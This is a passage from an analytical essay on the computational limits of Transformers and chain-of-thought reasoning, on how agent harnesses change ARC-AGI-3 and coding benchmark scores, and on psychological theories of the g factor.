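Computer scientists describe this kind of computation with circuits. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed depth and a number of gates that grows only polynomially (as n², say, but not as 2ⁿ). The gates compute "and", "or", "not" and "majority", and each gate can have any number of inputs. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) explains why Transformers that answer immediately fall within this class. One can replace every operation in a layer with a small circuit of fixed depth, then stack the circuits for all the layers. Since the number of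 layers is fixed, the depth of the whole circuit is too. The majority gates compute attention's averages.

This argument assumes that the precision of the network's numbers grows with the logarithm of the prompt's length, reaching about 17 bits at 100,000 tokens. With a fixed number of bits, the network falls into an even weaker class of circuits that has no majority gates.

TC⁰ includes counting, sorting and multiplication, but it probably does not include a shell game with five cups. In this game, the player sees a long list of rearrangements and has to work out where every cup ends up. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) uses this example because, if a standard conjecture about circuits is true, no fixed-depth Transformer can solve it for lists of every length.

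One way to solve this problem is to merge neighboring rearrangements in pairs. This turns 1,024 rearrangements into 512, then 256, and reaches the answer in ten rounds. A list twice as long takes one more round, so a long enough list will need more layers than any fixed network has. But if each round took two layers, a network with 60 layers would have enough depth for about a billion rearrangements, far more than fit in a prompt. Too few layers is therefore unlikely to be the reason a large model loses track of the cups after 50 moves.

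Peng and colleagues list other problems that multi-layer Transformers can't solve for all input sizes if widely accepted conjectures hold. One is derivability, which means determining whether some series of permitted steps leads from a starting point to a goal. They note that these results also apply only when the number of steps exceeds the logarithm of the prompt's length.

All these limits depend on conjectures because nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Nearly all computer scientists believe it is, but Kolaitis and Sengupta list the question as open.

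### What a chain of thought adds

A model that writes out its reasoning can record the positions of the cups after each move. It runs through all its layers again for each new token and can use what it has already written, so the number of rounds grows with the length of the written reasoning.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) analyzes how much computational power a chain of thought of a given length adds to a transformer.

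| Steps written before the answer | For an input of 1,000 tokens | What a fixed-depth Transformer can compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | About 10 | Little or nothing more |
| Proportional to n | About 1,000 | Anything a finite-state machine can do |
| Polynomial in n | 1,000,000 if n² | Every problem in P, and no others |

A finite-state machine has a fixed number of states and updates its state after each input. Five cups have 120 possible arrangements, so tracking them takes a machine with 120 states and one written step per move.

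The proof for longer chains has the Transformer imitate a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on a long tape. The network has no tape, but its chain records each movement of the machine and each symbol written. To find the symbol at the current position, the network does three things:

1. It adds up the past movements to get the position.
2. It finds the last step at which the machine was there.
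3. It reads the symbol written at that step.

The construction needs some idealizations. The attention heads average equally over the best-matching tokens and ignore all others, a token can't attend to itself, and one normalization step is slightly more general than usual. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, a 2026 proof gets a similar result with ordinary softmax attention, showing that a Transformer with no limit on the length of its chain can simulate any Turing machine.

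Less is known about the shortest chain that a problem requires. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) studies networks in which each head attends to exactly one token. According to *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026), such networks need a number of steps at least proportional to n to multiply, find a median, or determine whether a string has an odd number of ones. The one-token restriction matters for the last problem, because heads that average over many tokens can count the ones and solve it without a chain. Proving that a problem needs many more steps than n log n would be extremely hard, since the proof would also solve old problems about Turing machines.

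### What tools and outside memory add

A model can already solve every problem in P with a long enough chain of steps, so a calculator or code interpreter doesn't let it solve any more of them in principle. These tools make the same computations more efficient and reliable, since a few lines of code can replace a million written steps.

Outside memory removes a different limit, the size of the context window. In the theorems, the chain can grow as long as the problem requires, but a real model can read only a fixed number of tokens, such as 256,000. Once the chain outgrows that window, the model can no longer see the beginning. If the harness lets the model save notes to files and read them back, it can continue until storage runs out.

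The model still has to choose the right tool and save the right notes. The theorems don't show that it will, because they are about what a model could do with some setting of its weights. Merrill and Sabharwal chose their weights by hand, and training may never find such weights.

The experiment by Kohli and colleagues is a clear example. Their ordinary eight-layer network never learned to combine facts it had seen only separately. Yet it could have represented the same solution as the network that ran four layers twice, if its last four layers had been exact copies of its first four. It often found the intermediate person in the chain but failed to take the second step. Nothing in its training had pushed it to store the facts needed for that step in its later layers as well.

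Impossibility proofs carry over to trained networks more directly. If no weights can do a task, training can't find any that do.

### How errors add up

Trained networks also make mistakes, which the theorems don't cover. If each step is right 99 percent of the time and errors are independent, the chance of getting all 100 steps right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent.

Checking each step makes a long task much more likely to succeed. Suppose a model gets 99 percent of steps right, and a checker catches 90 percent of the wrong steps and never rejects a right one. The model repeats any step the checker rejects. On each attempt at a step, the chance of an error that gets past the checker is 0.1 percent. The share of errors among accepted steps is therefore 0.001 / 0.991, or about 0.1 percent, so a task of 100 steps succeeds about 90 percent of the time. Checking only the final result, and starting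 over if the checker finds a mistake, is much less useful on long tasks.

| Method | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No checking | 37% | 0.004% |
| Check the final result and start over | 85% | 0.04% |
| Check every step and repeat it | 90% | 36% |

Checking every step also takes fewer attempts, about 101 to complete 100 steps, while starting over takes about 233. Simon's watchmaker Hora had the same advantage, because when he was interrupted he lost only the unit he was working on.

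These figures assume that errors are independent, and they may not be. An early mistake may make later ones more likely, because the model keeps reading its own wrong result. A model may also notice a contradiction and correct itself. Errors may also share a cause. Suppose a model misunderstands 1 percent of tasks and gets every step of those wrong, but makes no mistakes on the rest. Its average error per step is still 1 percent, yet it completes 99 percent of tasks. Repeating a step won't help with the tasks it fails, since it will misunderstand them again, and a checker built from the same model may well do the same.

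### From multiplication to a million moves

In *Faith and Fate*, an influential 2023 study of long chains, Nouha Dziri and colleagues tested Transformers on multi-digit multiplication, logic puzzles, and choosing numbers from a list to get the largest sum without taking two neighbors. Performance fell quickly as the problems required more steps. As Zhang (2025) describes it in *Comprehension Without Competence*, their explanation was that the models matched pieces of a calculation to pieces they had often seen in training. Peng and colleagues thought their own theorems also explained much of the failure. But the theorems fit multiplication poorly because it is in TC⁰, so how the models learned seems a better explanation for that task.

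In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from researchers at Apple, tested models trained to reason at length. One of its puzzles was Towers of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks to another of three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models did well on small puzzles but failed completely beyond a certain size. Giving them the algorithm made little difference, and on the hardest puzzles they wrote less reasoning, despite having room for more.

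In a reply that listed the model Claude Opus as a co-author, Alex Lawsen argued that the experiment was unfair because the answers to the largest puzzles were too long for the models' output limits and some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. Models did much better on Towers of Hanoi when Lawsen asked them for a program that would print the moves. Zhang takes this as evidence that models are better at writing a procedure than at carrying it out.

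The output limit explains only some of the failures. At ten tokens per move, a solution for 15 disks takes about 330,000 tokens, which is too long. But a solution for ten disks takes only about 10,000, and models were already failing at around ten disks. Compounding error could account for much of that failure. A model that gets 99 percent of moves right would complete the 127 moves for seven disks 28 percent of the time, but the 1,023 moves for ten disks only 0.003 percent of the time. A small, constant error rate can therefore produce what looks like a sudden collapse, but it doesn't explain why the models wrote less on the hardest puzzles.

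In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues reported that their system, MAKER, had solved the same puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. MAKER chose each move by making several fresh calls to a small language model. Each call received the current position, the previous move and a rule for choosing the next one. MAKER counted each answer as a vote and continued until one answer led by a set number, discarding answers that were badly formatted or unusually long.

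Voting works extremely well if errors are independent. If a single vote is wrong with probability e, and all wrong votes agree (the worst case), the right answer reaches a lead of k votes first with probability

1 / (1 + (e / (1 − e))^k).

With e = 0.01 and a lead of three votes, about one move in a million is wrong, so the full run has a 34 percent chance of being perfect. With a lead of four, the chance rises to 99 percent. But if the model errs 60 percent of the time at some position, a lead of three gives the right answer there only 23 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for a single vote.

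The run shows that an unreliable model can be part of a reliable long process. It didn't test the harder half of the problem, because people had already divided the task into identical steps and supplied the rule for each one. No call had to plan or remember anything, and a short ordinary program could have produced the same moves. Voting also requires answers that software can easily compare. Two good plans for repairing a program may share almost no lines, and a mistake in the plan would affect every step that follows.

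### Claims of a fixed horizon

Some newer papers claim that language models have a built-in limit on how far they can reason. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, gave twelve models puzzles that required finding a series of moves to turn one arrangement into another. Without tools, accuracy fell below 50 percent once the shortest solution reached 19 to 31 moves, depending on the model. On the same puzzles, models that reasoned only in text scored 17 to 42 percent overall, while those that could use tools scored 76 to 94 percent.

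Guo and colleagues explain the decline with an error rate that rises along the chain, as attention has more and more text to search for the current state. Their figures for GPT-4o imply an error rate of 2 percent at the start that grows by 0.1 percentage points per step. The chance of m correct steps is then at most

exp(−0.02m − 0.001 · m(m + 1) / 2).

At m = 22 steps, the exponent is −0.44 − 0.253 = −0.693, which gives 50 percent accuracy. At 30 steps, the formula gives about 34 percent, which matches the measured accuracy. A constant error of 2 percent per step would give 55 percent.

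The close match is weaker evidence than it seems, since they fitted the formula to the same curve. They also found that the total capacity of attention doesn't limit the models. Describing an arrangement of 16 items takes about 44 bits, and they estimate that a single layer of GPT-4o could distinguish 2^18,425 states, equivalent to 18,425 bits. They call the link between their capacity theorem and the rising error rate an open problem. The spreading of attention they measured accounts for only about 11 percent of the rise in errors. They attribute the rest to weakening attention to the most important tokens, which they did not measure separately.

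To test whether the limit comes from the architecture, they trained a model further on solutions of the ideal length and gained only 0.9 percentage points. That rules out this kind of training as a remedy, but not reinforcement learning, which worked much better than imitation in Yuan and colleagues' experiments. The puzzles required the models to find a solution as well as keep track of it, so failures of search may explain some of the decline.

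In a doctoral thesis also titled *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) makes the much stronger claim that no amount of training can move the limit. This conflicts with the 2026 proof that a softmax Transformer can simulate any Turing machine. If some weights allow correct chains of any length, the architecture alone can't impose a ceiling of about 30 steps. Guo derives this ceiling by also assuming that errors enter the chain and that each layer amplifies them by about the same factor, which is an assumption about particular weights.

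The theorems in the thesis are also hard to connect to its measurements. One theorem defines depth as the number of reasoning tokens multiplied by the number of layers, but the experiments count digits, lines of proof or moves. Llama-2 7B has 32 layers, so its measured horizon of about 27 is less than one reasoning token in the theorem's units. A related bound allows plans of 89 steps in a block-stacking puzzle, but the longest reliable plans had fewer than two steps. Guo acknowledges this roughly fifty-fold gap and regards the bound as a guide to how capacity grows.

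Zhang also infers too much from failures. In one of his examples, Claude Sonnet 4 explained correctly how to compare decimals and then stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. He argues that the feed-forward parts of a Transformer can only approximate exact symbolic operations. That may be true for numbers of unlimited length, but for numbers of up to four digits there are finitely many cases, and a large enough network can represent them all. The example shows that a particular model was unreliable, which is a serious practical problem, but it doesn't show that Transformers can't compare such numbers exactly.

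### Limits that people share

Several of these limits also apply to people. Someone who hears a thousand rearrangements of five cups has to follow them in order, and will probably lose track much sooner than a model that writes down each position. If a problem takes an enormous number of steps by any method, a person can't solve it quickly either. Human errors compound, which is why bookkeepers enter each transaction twice and pilots read checklists aloud.

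A person who has to answer at once is somewhat like a network without a chain of thought, because both have time for only a few rounds of processing. Both can do much more with extra time and somewhere to write. The theorems therefore give no reason to think that people can carry out computations that a model with enough steps and outside memory can't. They don't show whether people or models are better at working out what the steps should be.

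## Whether the software around a model counts towards its intelligence

A better harness can raise a score while the model's weights stay the same. In 2026 this led to a public dispute over ARC-AGI-3, the newest benchmark in Chollet's series. The ARC Prize Foundation, which publishes it, kept the harness minimal because it wanted to measure models. OpenAI replied that this harness made its models look much worse than they were.

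### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small games on a 64-by-64 grid of colored cells. A player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but gets no explanation of what the objects are, what the keys do or how to win. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) describes a game called FT09 in which small patterned tiles show which neighboring tiles must match a reference color and which must differ from it. The player can discover this only by clicking on tiles and watching the colors change. Later levels add controls that change several tiles at once. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the difficulty is meant to come from composition, because later levels require ideas learned on earlier ones.

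An agent earns nothing for a level it doesn't finish. For a finished level it earns

(h / a)²,

where a is the number of actions it took and h is a human baseline. If h is 10 and a is 20, the score is 25 percent. If a is 50, the score is 4 percent, and the foundation stops any attempt that goes beyond five times the human number. Reasoning and tool calls don't count as actions, so the score rewards an agent for needing little experience of the game, however much computation it uses. Later levels also weigh more. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the fifth for 5/15.

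The foundation changed the details soon after launch. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported in March 2026 that no level could score above 100 percent and that h came from the second-best of ten first-time players. By April, h came from roughly the middle of the players who had finished the level, and a fast agent could earn up to 115 percent. The extra credit can only offset slower levels in the same game. For example, an agent that matches the baseline on four levels and takes twice as many actions on the fifth scores 10/15 + 5/15 × 0.25 = 75 percent. If it earns 115 percent on each of the first four, its total rises to 85 percent. But an agent that finishes only three of the five levels can't get more than 6/15, or 40 percent. (Taken literally, the April formula allows 1.15² = 132 percent on a level, because it applies the cap before squaring.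 The accompanying text gives the limit as 115, and Lehmann and Vahdati calculate it that way.)

Twenty-five of the games are public. Another 55 are "semi-private", meaning the foundation uses them to test commercial models over the internet, and the last 55 are fully private. The private games are harder than the public ones and share few of their mechanics, so scores on the two sets are not comparable.

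Every leading model scored below 1 percent at launch. The Decoder reported 0.37 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 0.26 for GPT-5.4, 0.25 for Claude Opus 4.6 and zero for Grok-4.20. In the April version of the paper, Opus 4.6 leads with 0.50 percent, followed by Gemini with 0.40, GPT-5.4 with 0.20 and Grok-4.20 with 0.10. These rankings mean very little, since finishing one more opening level at human speed adds about 0.12 percentage points (1/15 of one game out of 55).

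The foundation also reported that people can solve 100 percent of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. This is a much weaker claim than saying that a typical person can finish them all.

### A harness made for the games

For the official launch scores, each model got no tools and the same short prompt, which began "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win". Chollet reasoned that ordinary people can play these games without special instructions, so a general intelligence shouldn't need them either.

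To see how much special help could raise scores, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses while they had access to only three of the public games. It then tested the harnesses on all the public games. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of the game TR87 but stayed at 0 on another game, BP35.

The Decoder describes TR87 as known and BP35 as unfamiliar, and the foundation likewise concludes that success on seen games doesn't carry over to unseen ones. But neither game is among the three that *ARC-AGI-3* lists as the researchers' targets. If both were new to the researchers, the harness transferred very well to one unfamiliar game and failed completely on another. Either way, Opus 4.6 could evidently read the grid and send valid moves, so the game's format wasn't the reason it had scored zero.

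### Two settings for GPT-5.6 Sol

Even the foundation's minimal harness had to manage the model's history, and OpenAI objected to how it did so. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so the model could still see its past moves and the short notes that went with them, but not the plans behind them. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest turns.

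OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 29, 2026) reports the effect of retaining the model's reasoning and using compaction, which replaces old turns with a summary instead of deleting them. With both settings enabled, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI uses the same settings in ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex. The company estimated from gameplay logs that the average human tester had scored 48 percent.

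Sol's official score was 7.8 percent on the semi-private games, where Claude Opus 5 had just set the record with 30.2 percent. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Opus 5's 30.2 percent with Sol's 38.3 percent. That comparison can't show which model is better, because they played different games in different harnesses. The two settings raised Sol's score from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

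In a response that The Decoder added to the same article, Chollet ruled out harnesses that are custom-made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He accepted general-purpose settings that are available to every customer and weren't developed for ARC-AGI-3. These settings differ between companies, which makes comparisons between their models less fair, but he found this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

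Harnesses of the kind he ruled out can raise scores much further. Lehmann and Vahdati list three, Tycho, VISTA and AVO, that reportedly score 100 percent on the public games with Opus 5. In Tycho, the model writes a program that simulates the game and corrects it during play. Tycho reportedly also scores 100 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol, so the same model has scored 13.3, 38.3 and 100 percent on the same public games. But developers can study the public games for as long as they like, and Tycho's developers used the whole public set to choose between versions of their system. The foundation has released a program that scores 100 percent on all 25 public games by replaying human players' moves.

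### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

In September the foundation tested a stronger OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, under both conditions and on the semi-private games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness lets a model carry forward any notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the provider's own features for managing history, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction.

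| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two best scores, 62.7 and 99.9 percent, come from different effort settings, so the fairest comparisons are within a row. The Adapter was also cheaper, at $17,332 compared with $26,098 at maximum effort.

Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 34 points higher in the Adapter with reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. With effort set to none, the Adapter raised Astra's score by more than 60 points, even though the model presumably had little or no private reasoning to retain. Most of that gain therefore probably came from summarizing old turns instead of losing them.

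Constantin's title goes too far, though. In the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8 percent on the semi-private games and Astra scored 62.7 percent. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol scored 38.3 percent on the easier public games, while Astra was close to perfect on the harder ones. Changing the model therefore mattered at least as much as changing the harness.

Astra also did well on the kind of efficiency that Chollet cares about. At maximum effort in the Adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline is the median number of actions among people who finished each level, so it leaves out everyone who got stuck. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems could finish the games. However, Astra's run at high effort cost about $340 per game ($18,817 over 55 games), while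 the foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

The foundation does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of what people deal with. Training on similar tasks may also explain part of the score, as with the earlier ARC benchmarks.

### Which kind of memory helps

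A model can often make up for lost history by looking something up again. Lencevicius (2026), in *When the Harness Decides Success*, tested when this works, using short artificial tasks in which a model had to choose between ten options based on a fact it had seen many steps earlier. With its full history, a small OpenAI model was right in all 200 cases. It was also right every time when the harness dropped old turns but the model could look the fact up. When old turns were dropped and it could not look the fact up, it was right in only 15 of 200 cases, about what guessing would achieve.

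ARC-AGI-3 contains many facts that a player can't look up. The game never displays an explanation of what a red tile does, for example, so a player who works it out has to remember it or write it down.

Lencevicius then measured how much each difference between the two harnesses contributed to the gap for another model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, on four public games. Unlike the Adapter, the Standard harness drops old turns instead of summarizing them, invites the model to write notes, and doesn't return the model's earlier reasoning to it. He changed one of these three features at a time.

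| What the harness kept | FT09 | SB26 | R11L | CD82 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent turns, with notes (Standard) | 18.1 | 5.4 | 6.5 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| Summaries, with notes | 100 | 100 | 11.2 | 41.1 | 63.1 |
| Summaries, no invitation to take notes | 18.1 | 100 | 14.3 | 13.0 | 36.3 |
| Summaries and earlier reasoning (Adapter) | 100 | 100 | 14.3 | 73.0 | 71.8 |

The gap between 71.8 and 9.2 is about 63 points. Summarizing old turns while keeping the invitation to take notes recovers 86 percent of it. Without the invitation, the recovery is 43 percent, and returning the earlier reasoning then adds the remaining 57 percent.

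The 57 percent measures what earlier reasoning adds for a model that is not asked to take notes. With both summaries and notes, anything else could add only about 9 points. Notes and retained reasoning both carry the model's conclusions forward, so their benefits probably overlap considerably. Lencevicius did not test a harness with both, so the size of the overlap is unknown.

Each score in the table is from a single run, and scores varied widely between runs. Two attempts at FT09 in the Standard harness scored 58.2 and 18.1. The 18.1 for FT09 without notes is from a run that replaced an earlier one, which scored 71.4 before ending in an error. Counting the earlier run would cut the share of retained reasoning from 57 to 35 percent. Lencevicius also picked games with large published gaps. The experiment is good evidence that losing old turns can ruin a game, but it can't show how much each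 remedy contributes.

### Harnesses on ordinary work

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the harness now often matters more than the model on long tasks when the models are of similar strength. On the programming benchmark SWE-bench Pro, six leading models in the same harness scored within 4.9 points of each other, while changing the harness raised Claude Opus 4.5's score by 9.5 points. This conclusion depends partly on the restriction to similar models, because models chosen for being about equally good will differ little in performance however much the harness matters.

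A better test runs many models in many harnesses. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) did this with ten models and seven harnesses, on 274 office and programming tasks such as cleaning sales data or updating a set of records. Software checked the finished files and gave partial credit. For nine of the ten models, the best harness beat the worst by 5.0 to 9.5 points out of 100. The tenth, a small version of Qwen, scored 65.1 in one harness and 25.9 in another. By comparison, the strongest and weakest models in the OpenCode harness were about 12 points apart.

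No harness was best for every model. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the same with four other models on six benchmarks. But matching harnesses to models brought little benefit on average. When Yao and colleagues used some of the tasks to choose a harness for each model and tested the choice on the rest, the mean score changed by at most 0.14 points compared with using one harness for all models. The share of tasks completed without a fault rose by 2.5 to 2.7 points. Yao and colleagues ran each combination of model and harness only once per task, so some of the differences between individual scores are due to chance.

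These effects are far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. One likely reason is that all seven harnesses are full products with tools and some way of managing a long history, while the Standard harness leaves out much of this. Another is that an agent doing office work can look up what it has forgotten, for example by reopening a spreadsheet. Lencevicius found that a short memory did no harm in that situation.

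### Models that build their own harness

A harness built by engineers partly reflects their intelligence, so a better test of the system's intelligence is whether it can build the harness itself. Lehmann and Vahdati gave models this task.

1. Each model started with a description of the game interface, a way to call itself and a general coding tool. It got no strategy and no advice on how to design the harness.
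2. It built a complete harness and played five of the public games through it.
3. It received its own code, scores, costs and records of play, and could revise anything or leave the harness as it was. It then played the five games again and made a second revision.
4. The researchers tested all three versions on the other 20 public games, which had given the model no feedback.

The experiment used seven models, two of them at two levels of reasoning effort, which made nine conditions. Running the process three times for each condition produced 27 lineages, each with an original harness and two revisions.

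The models varied widely in how well they built harnesses. On the 20 held-out games, the first harnesses scored from 0 to 97.1 percent, with an average of 24.5. GPT-6 Astra's final versions scored between 92.6 and 97.6 percent, while Claude Sonnet 5's stayed below 1 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol also did badly when it played through harnesses that Sonnet 5 had built, so Sonnet's low scores were at least partly due to its harnesses. Two weaker OpenAI models struggled with playing instead, and did badly even in harnesses that Sol had built.

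Learning from experience worked much less well. After two revisions, the average score rose by 8.4 points on the five games that had supplied feedback but by only 2.8 on the held-out games. The 95 percent interval for the held-out gain runs from −1.4 to 7.4, so the true average benefit could be zero or fairly useful. Fifteen lineages improved and 12 got worse. The 5.6-point difference between the two gains is an estimate of how much of the apparent progress was specific to the games the models had practiced on.

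Some individual changes to the harness had large effects on the score. In one lineage, Sol fixed how its harness used memory and limited its decisions, and its held-out score rose from 29.2 to 53.6 percent. In another, it replaced a chain of linked calls with independent ones and a small memory. That made each game much cheaper, but the score fell from 44.0 to 22.0 percent, which fits the other evidence about how forgetting affects a player. Small differences in score are less meaningful, because ten runs of one unchanged harness had a standard deviation of 4 points.

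The models were free to keep an earlier version but never did, and each of the 54 revisions added or removed at least 84 lines of code. If each lineage had used whichever of its three versions scored best on the five practice games, the average gain on the held-out games would have been 4.5 points (interval 0.8 to 8.7). Lehmann and Vahdati thought of this rule after seeing the results, so it needs a new test. Still, a person revising a working program would normally keep a copy and go back to it if the new version did worse, and the models had the scores needed to do this.

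Opus 5's self-built harnesses ended at 40.0 percent on the held-out games, far below the 100 percent the model reaches in Tycho. Human guidance explains only some of that difference. Tycho keeps a complete record of play and calls the model hundreds of times per game, whereas Opus 5 wrote most of its playing strategy into code beforehand and called itself only 14 to 18 times. The instructions told the models to be economical, which may have encouraged this approach.

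All 25 games are public, so some models may have been trained on them, which is an important weakness in a test of learning. The experiment also allowed only two revisions, and longer practice might have helped.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) helps explain when revising a harness works. It compares automatic revision of a shared harness with letting the model try each task five times on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. When no tests showed which answers were right, one attempt with the original harness succeeded 68.2 percent of the time. Choosing the best of five attempts raised this to 72.3 percent, while the revised harness reached 67.4 percent. On ARC-AGI-3, however, letting the model revise its harness separately for each game scored 80 percent higher in relative terms than repeated attempts with a fixed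 harness.

So models can already adapt a harness to the game they are playing, and they do it best when the game gives them plenty of feedback. They are much less reliable at using a few games to find harness improvements that also help on others.

### Memory, engineering and self-made tools

General memory has the strongest case for counting towards a system's intelligence. Keeping summaries and earlier reasoning requires no knowledge of any particular game, and it helps with almost any long task. The human testers also kept their memories between moves. Anyone who thinks generality lies in the learner should want this kind of memory in the test, because a player that keeps losing its conclusions can't show how well it learns. Chollet's rule about general-purpose settings in effect allows it. The Adapter still doesn't make the conditions equal, because a model gets a written record of what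 it has seen, while the human testers had no scratch pad.

People who think general intelligence can be assembled from parts can also cite memory, a simple component that makes a whole system far more capable. But Sol did much worse than Astra with similar memory settings, because memory only lets a model use what it can work out.

Task-specific engineering is harder to count towards a system's intelligence, because Chollet would treat an engineer's strategies as priors. On the assembly view, it need not matter who supplied a component, only whether good harnesses can be built quickly enough for each new kind of task. Drexler would answer that building a harness is one more service, and Lehmann and Vahdati's experiment tests this almost directly. So far, that service works very well with the strongest model and poorly with most of the others.

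Software built for one benchmark can also be fairly general within that benchmark. ARC Prize gave the first milestone prize in its 2026 competition to The Duck, a harness in which a small open model plays by writing and running Python. According to Lencevicius, all three winners of the second milestone prize built on The Duck. Testing such a design unchanged on office work would show whether its ideas are useful for exploring unfamiliar systems or mainly for playing these games.

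Tools that a model makes for itself while it works are the strongest evidence of the three. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it execute code. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find its way, then one to handle combat and another to predict the guards' patrols. It also wrote a script to compare its predictions with what happened on the screen. No engineer had told Astra what these programs should do, so writing them was much closer to acquiring a skill than to receiving one. ARC Prize still treats the results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, and rightly so.

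Sutton wants agents to make their own components in this way, but he also wants them to keep learning, whereas Astra made new tools for each game and its weights did not change. The result also fits the assembly view, since the finished player is a collection of narrow programs that work together. But a single broad model made these programs, so they don't show that narrow parts can produce generality by themselves.

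The same tools bear on whether neural networks can handle systematic structure. Marcus could point out that Astra used explicit programs when it could. But it reached 99.9 percent in the Adapter, which gave it no such programming environment. It also invented a compact notation for some games in its written notes, with symbols for the objects, their positions and the order for lengthening or shortening each mechanism. Reusable symbols seem to have helped Astra a great deal, and in this case the network came up with them itself.

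## How people select and combine mental operations

Psychologists still disagree about whether human generality comes from one general ability or from many parts that work together. Comparisons between AI systems and people usually take this generality for granted.

### The g factor

Scores on mental tests correlate positively even when the tests seem to have little in common, such as a vocabulary test and a test of rotating shapes in one's head. Charles Spearman reported this kind of pattern in 1904, and hundreds of studies have found it since. Psychologists call it the positive manifold.

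Spearman attributed these correlations to the common factor g. In the simplest version, each test i has a loading λ_i, which is its correlation with g, and the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings:

r_ij = λ_i λ_j.

If reasoning, vocabulary and mental rotation have g loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, their correlations should be 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42. Squaring a loading gives the share of the differences in scores on that test that g accounts for, here 64, 49 and 36 percent, an average of about 50 percent. Real figures are similar. *Process Overlap Theory* (Kovacs and Conway, 2016) cites estimates of 40 and 50 percent for varied sets of tests.

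Tests with similar content correlate more strongly than a single factor predicts, so later models have levels in between. The most widely used is Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, named after three psychologists. It has g at the top and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. *General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations for Mathematics* (2025) lists eight broad abilities in the middle:

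- comprehension-knowledge, such as vocabulary and other things learned from one's culture
- fluid reasoning, or solving unfamiliar problems
- working memory, or holding information in mind while using it
- learning efficiency
- retrieval fluency
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- processing speed

The number varies, and *Cognitive–Mathematics Relations* (2026) counts 17. It describes the theory as a taxonomy, which sorts tests but doesn't explain how the abilities work. Even the theorists the theory is named after disagreed about g. According to *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years* (2023), John Horn considered g a statistical abstraction, while John Carroll defended it but granted that it might be a "mathematical artifact".

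If all the correlations between a set of tests are positive, factor analysis can extract a general factor, g, that correlates positively with every test. Finding g therefore adds nothing to the finding that the correlations are positive, and those correlations still need an explanation.

Kovacs and Conway argue that people don't use one general ability for every test. Brain damage can impair spatial ability and spare verbal ability, or the reverse. Scores on Raven's matrices, a test of fluid reasoning, have risen by as much as 15 IQ points per generation, while vocabulary and mental arithmetic have gained only two or three points in half a century. A defender of general ability can reply that these changes affect only narrower abilities. Correlations between test scores can't show which view is right, because models without a general ability produce the same correlations.

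### Two ways to get g from many parts

*A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) introduces mutualism, the theory that mental abilities start out unrelated and become correlated because they help each other grow. For example, better short-term memory helps a child develop better strategies, which in turn make memory more efficient. The paper compares this to a group of lakes, where those with cleaner water might also have more kinds of plants and fish because water, plants and fish affect one another, without any hidden quality behind all three.

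Their equation for the growth of ability i is

dx_i/dt = a_i x_i (1 − x_i / K_i) + a_i Σ_j M_ij x_j x_i / K_i.

Here x_i is the level of the ability, a_i is its growth rate, K_i is the level it would reach alone, and M_ij is how much ability j helps it. Growth stops when

x_i = K_i + Σ_j M_ij x_j.

In the main simulation, each of 1,000 simulated people had 16 abilities. K averaged 3 and every M was 0.05, so a typical ability ended at 12, the solution to x = 3 + 15 × 0.05x. The program drew each person's 16 values of K independently, so no common factor linked them. Even so, the final abilities correlated at about 0.5, and a single factor fitted them well.

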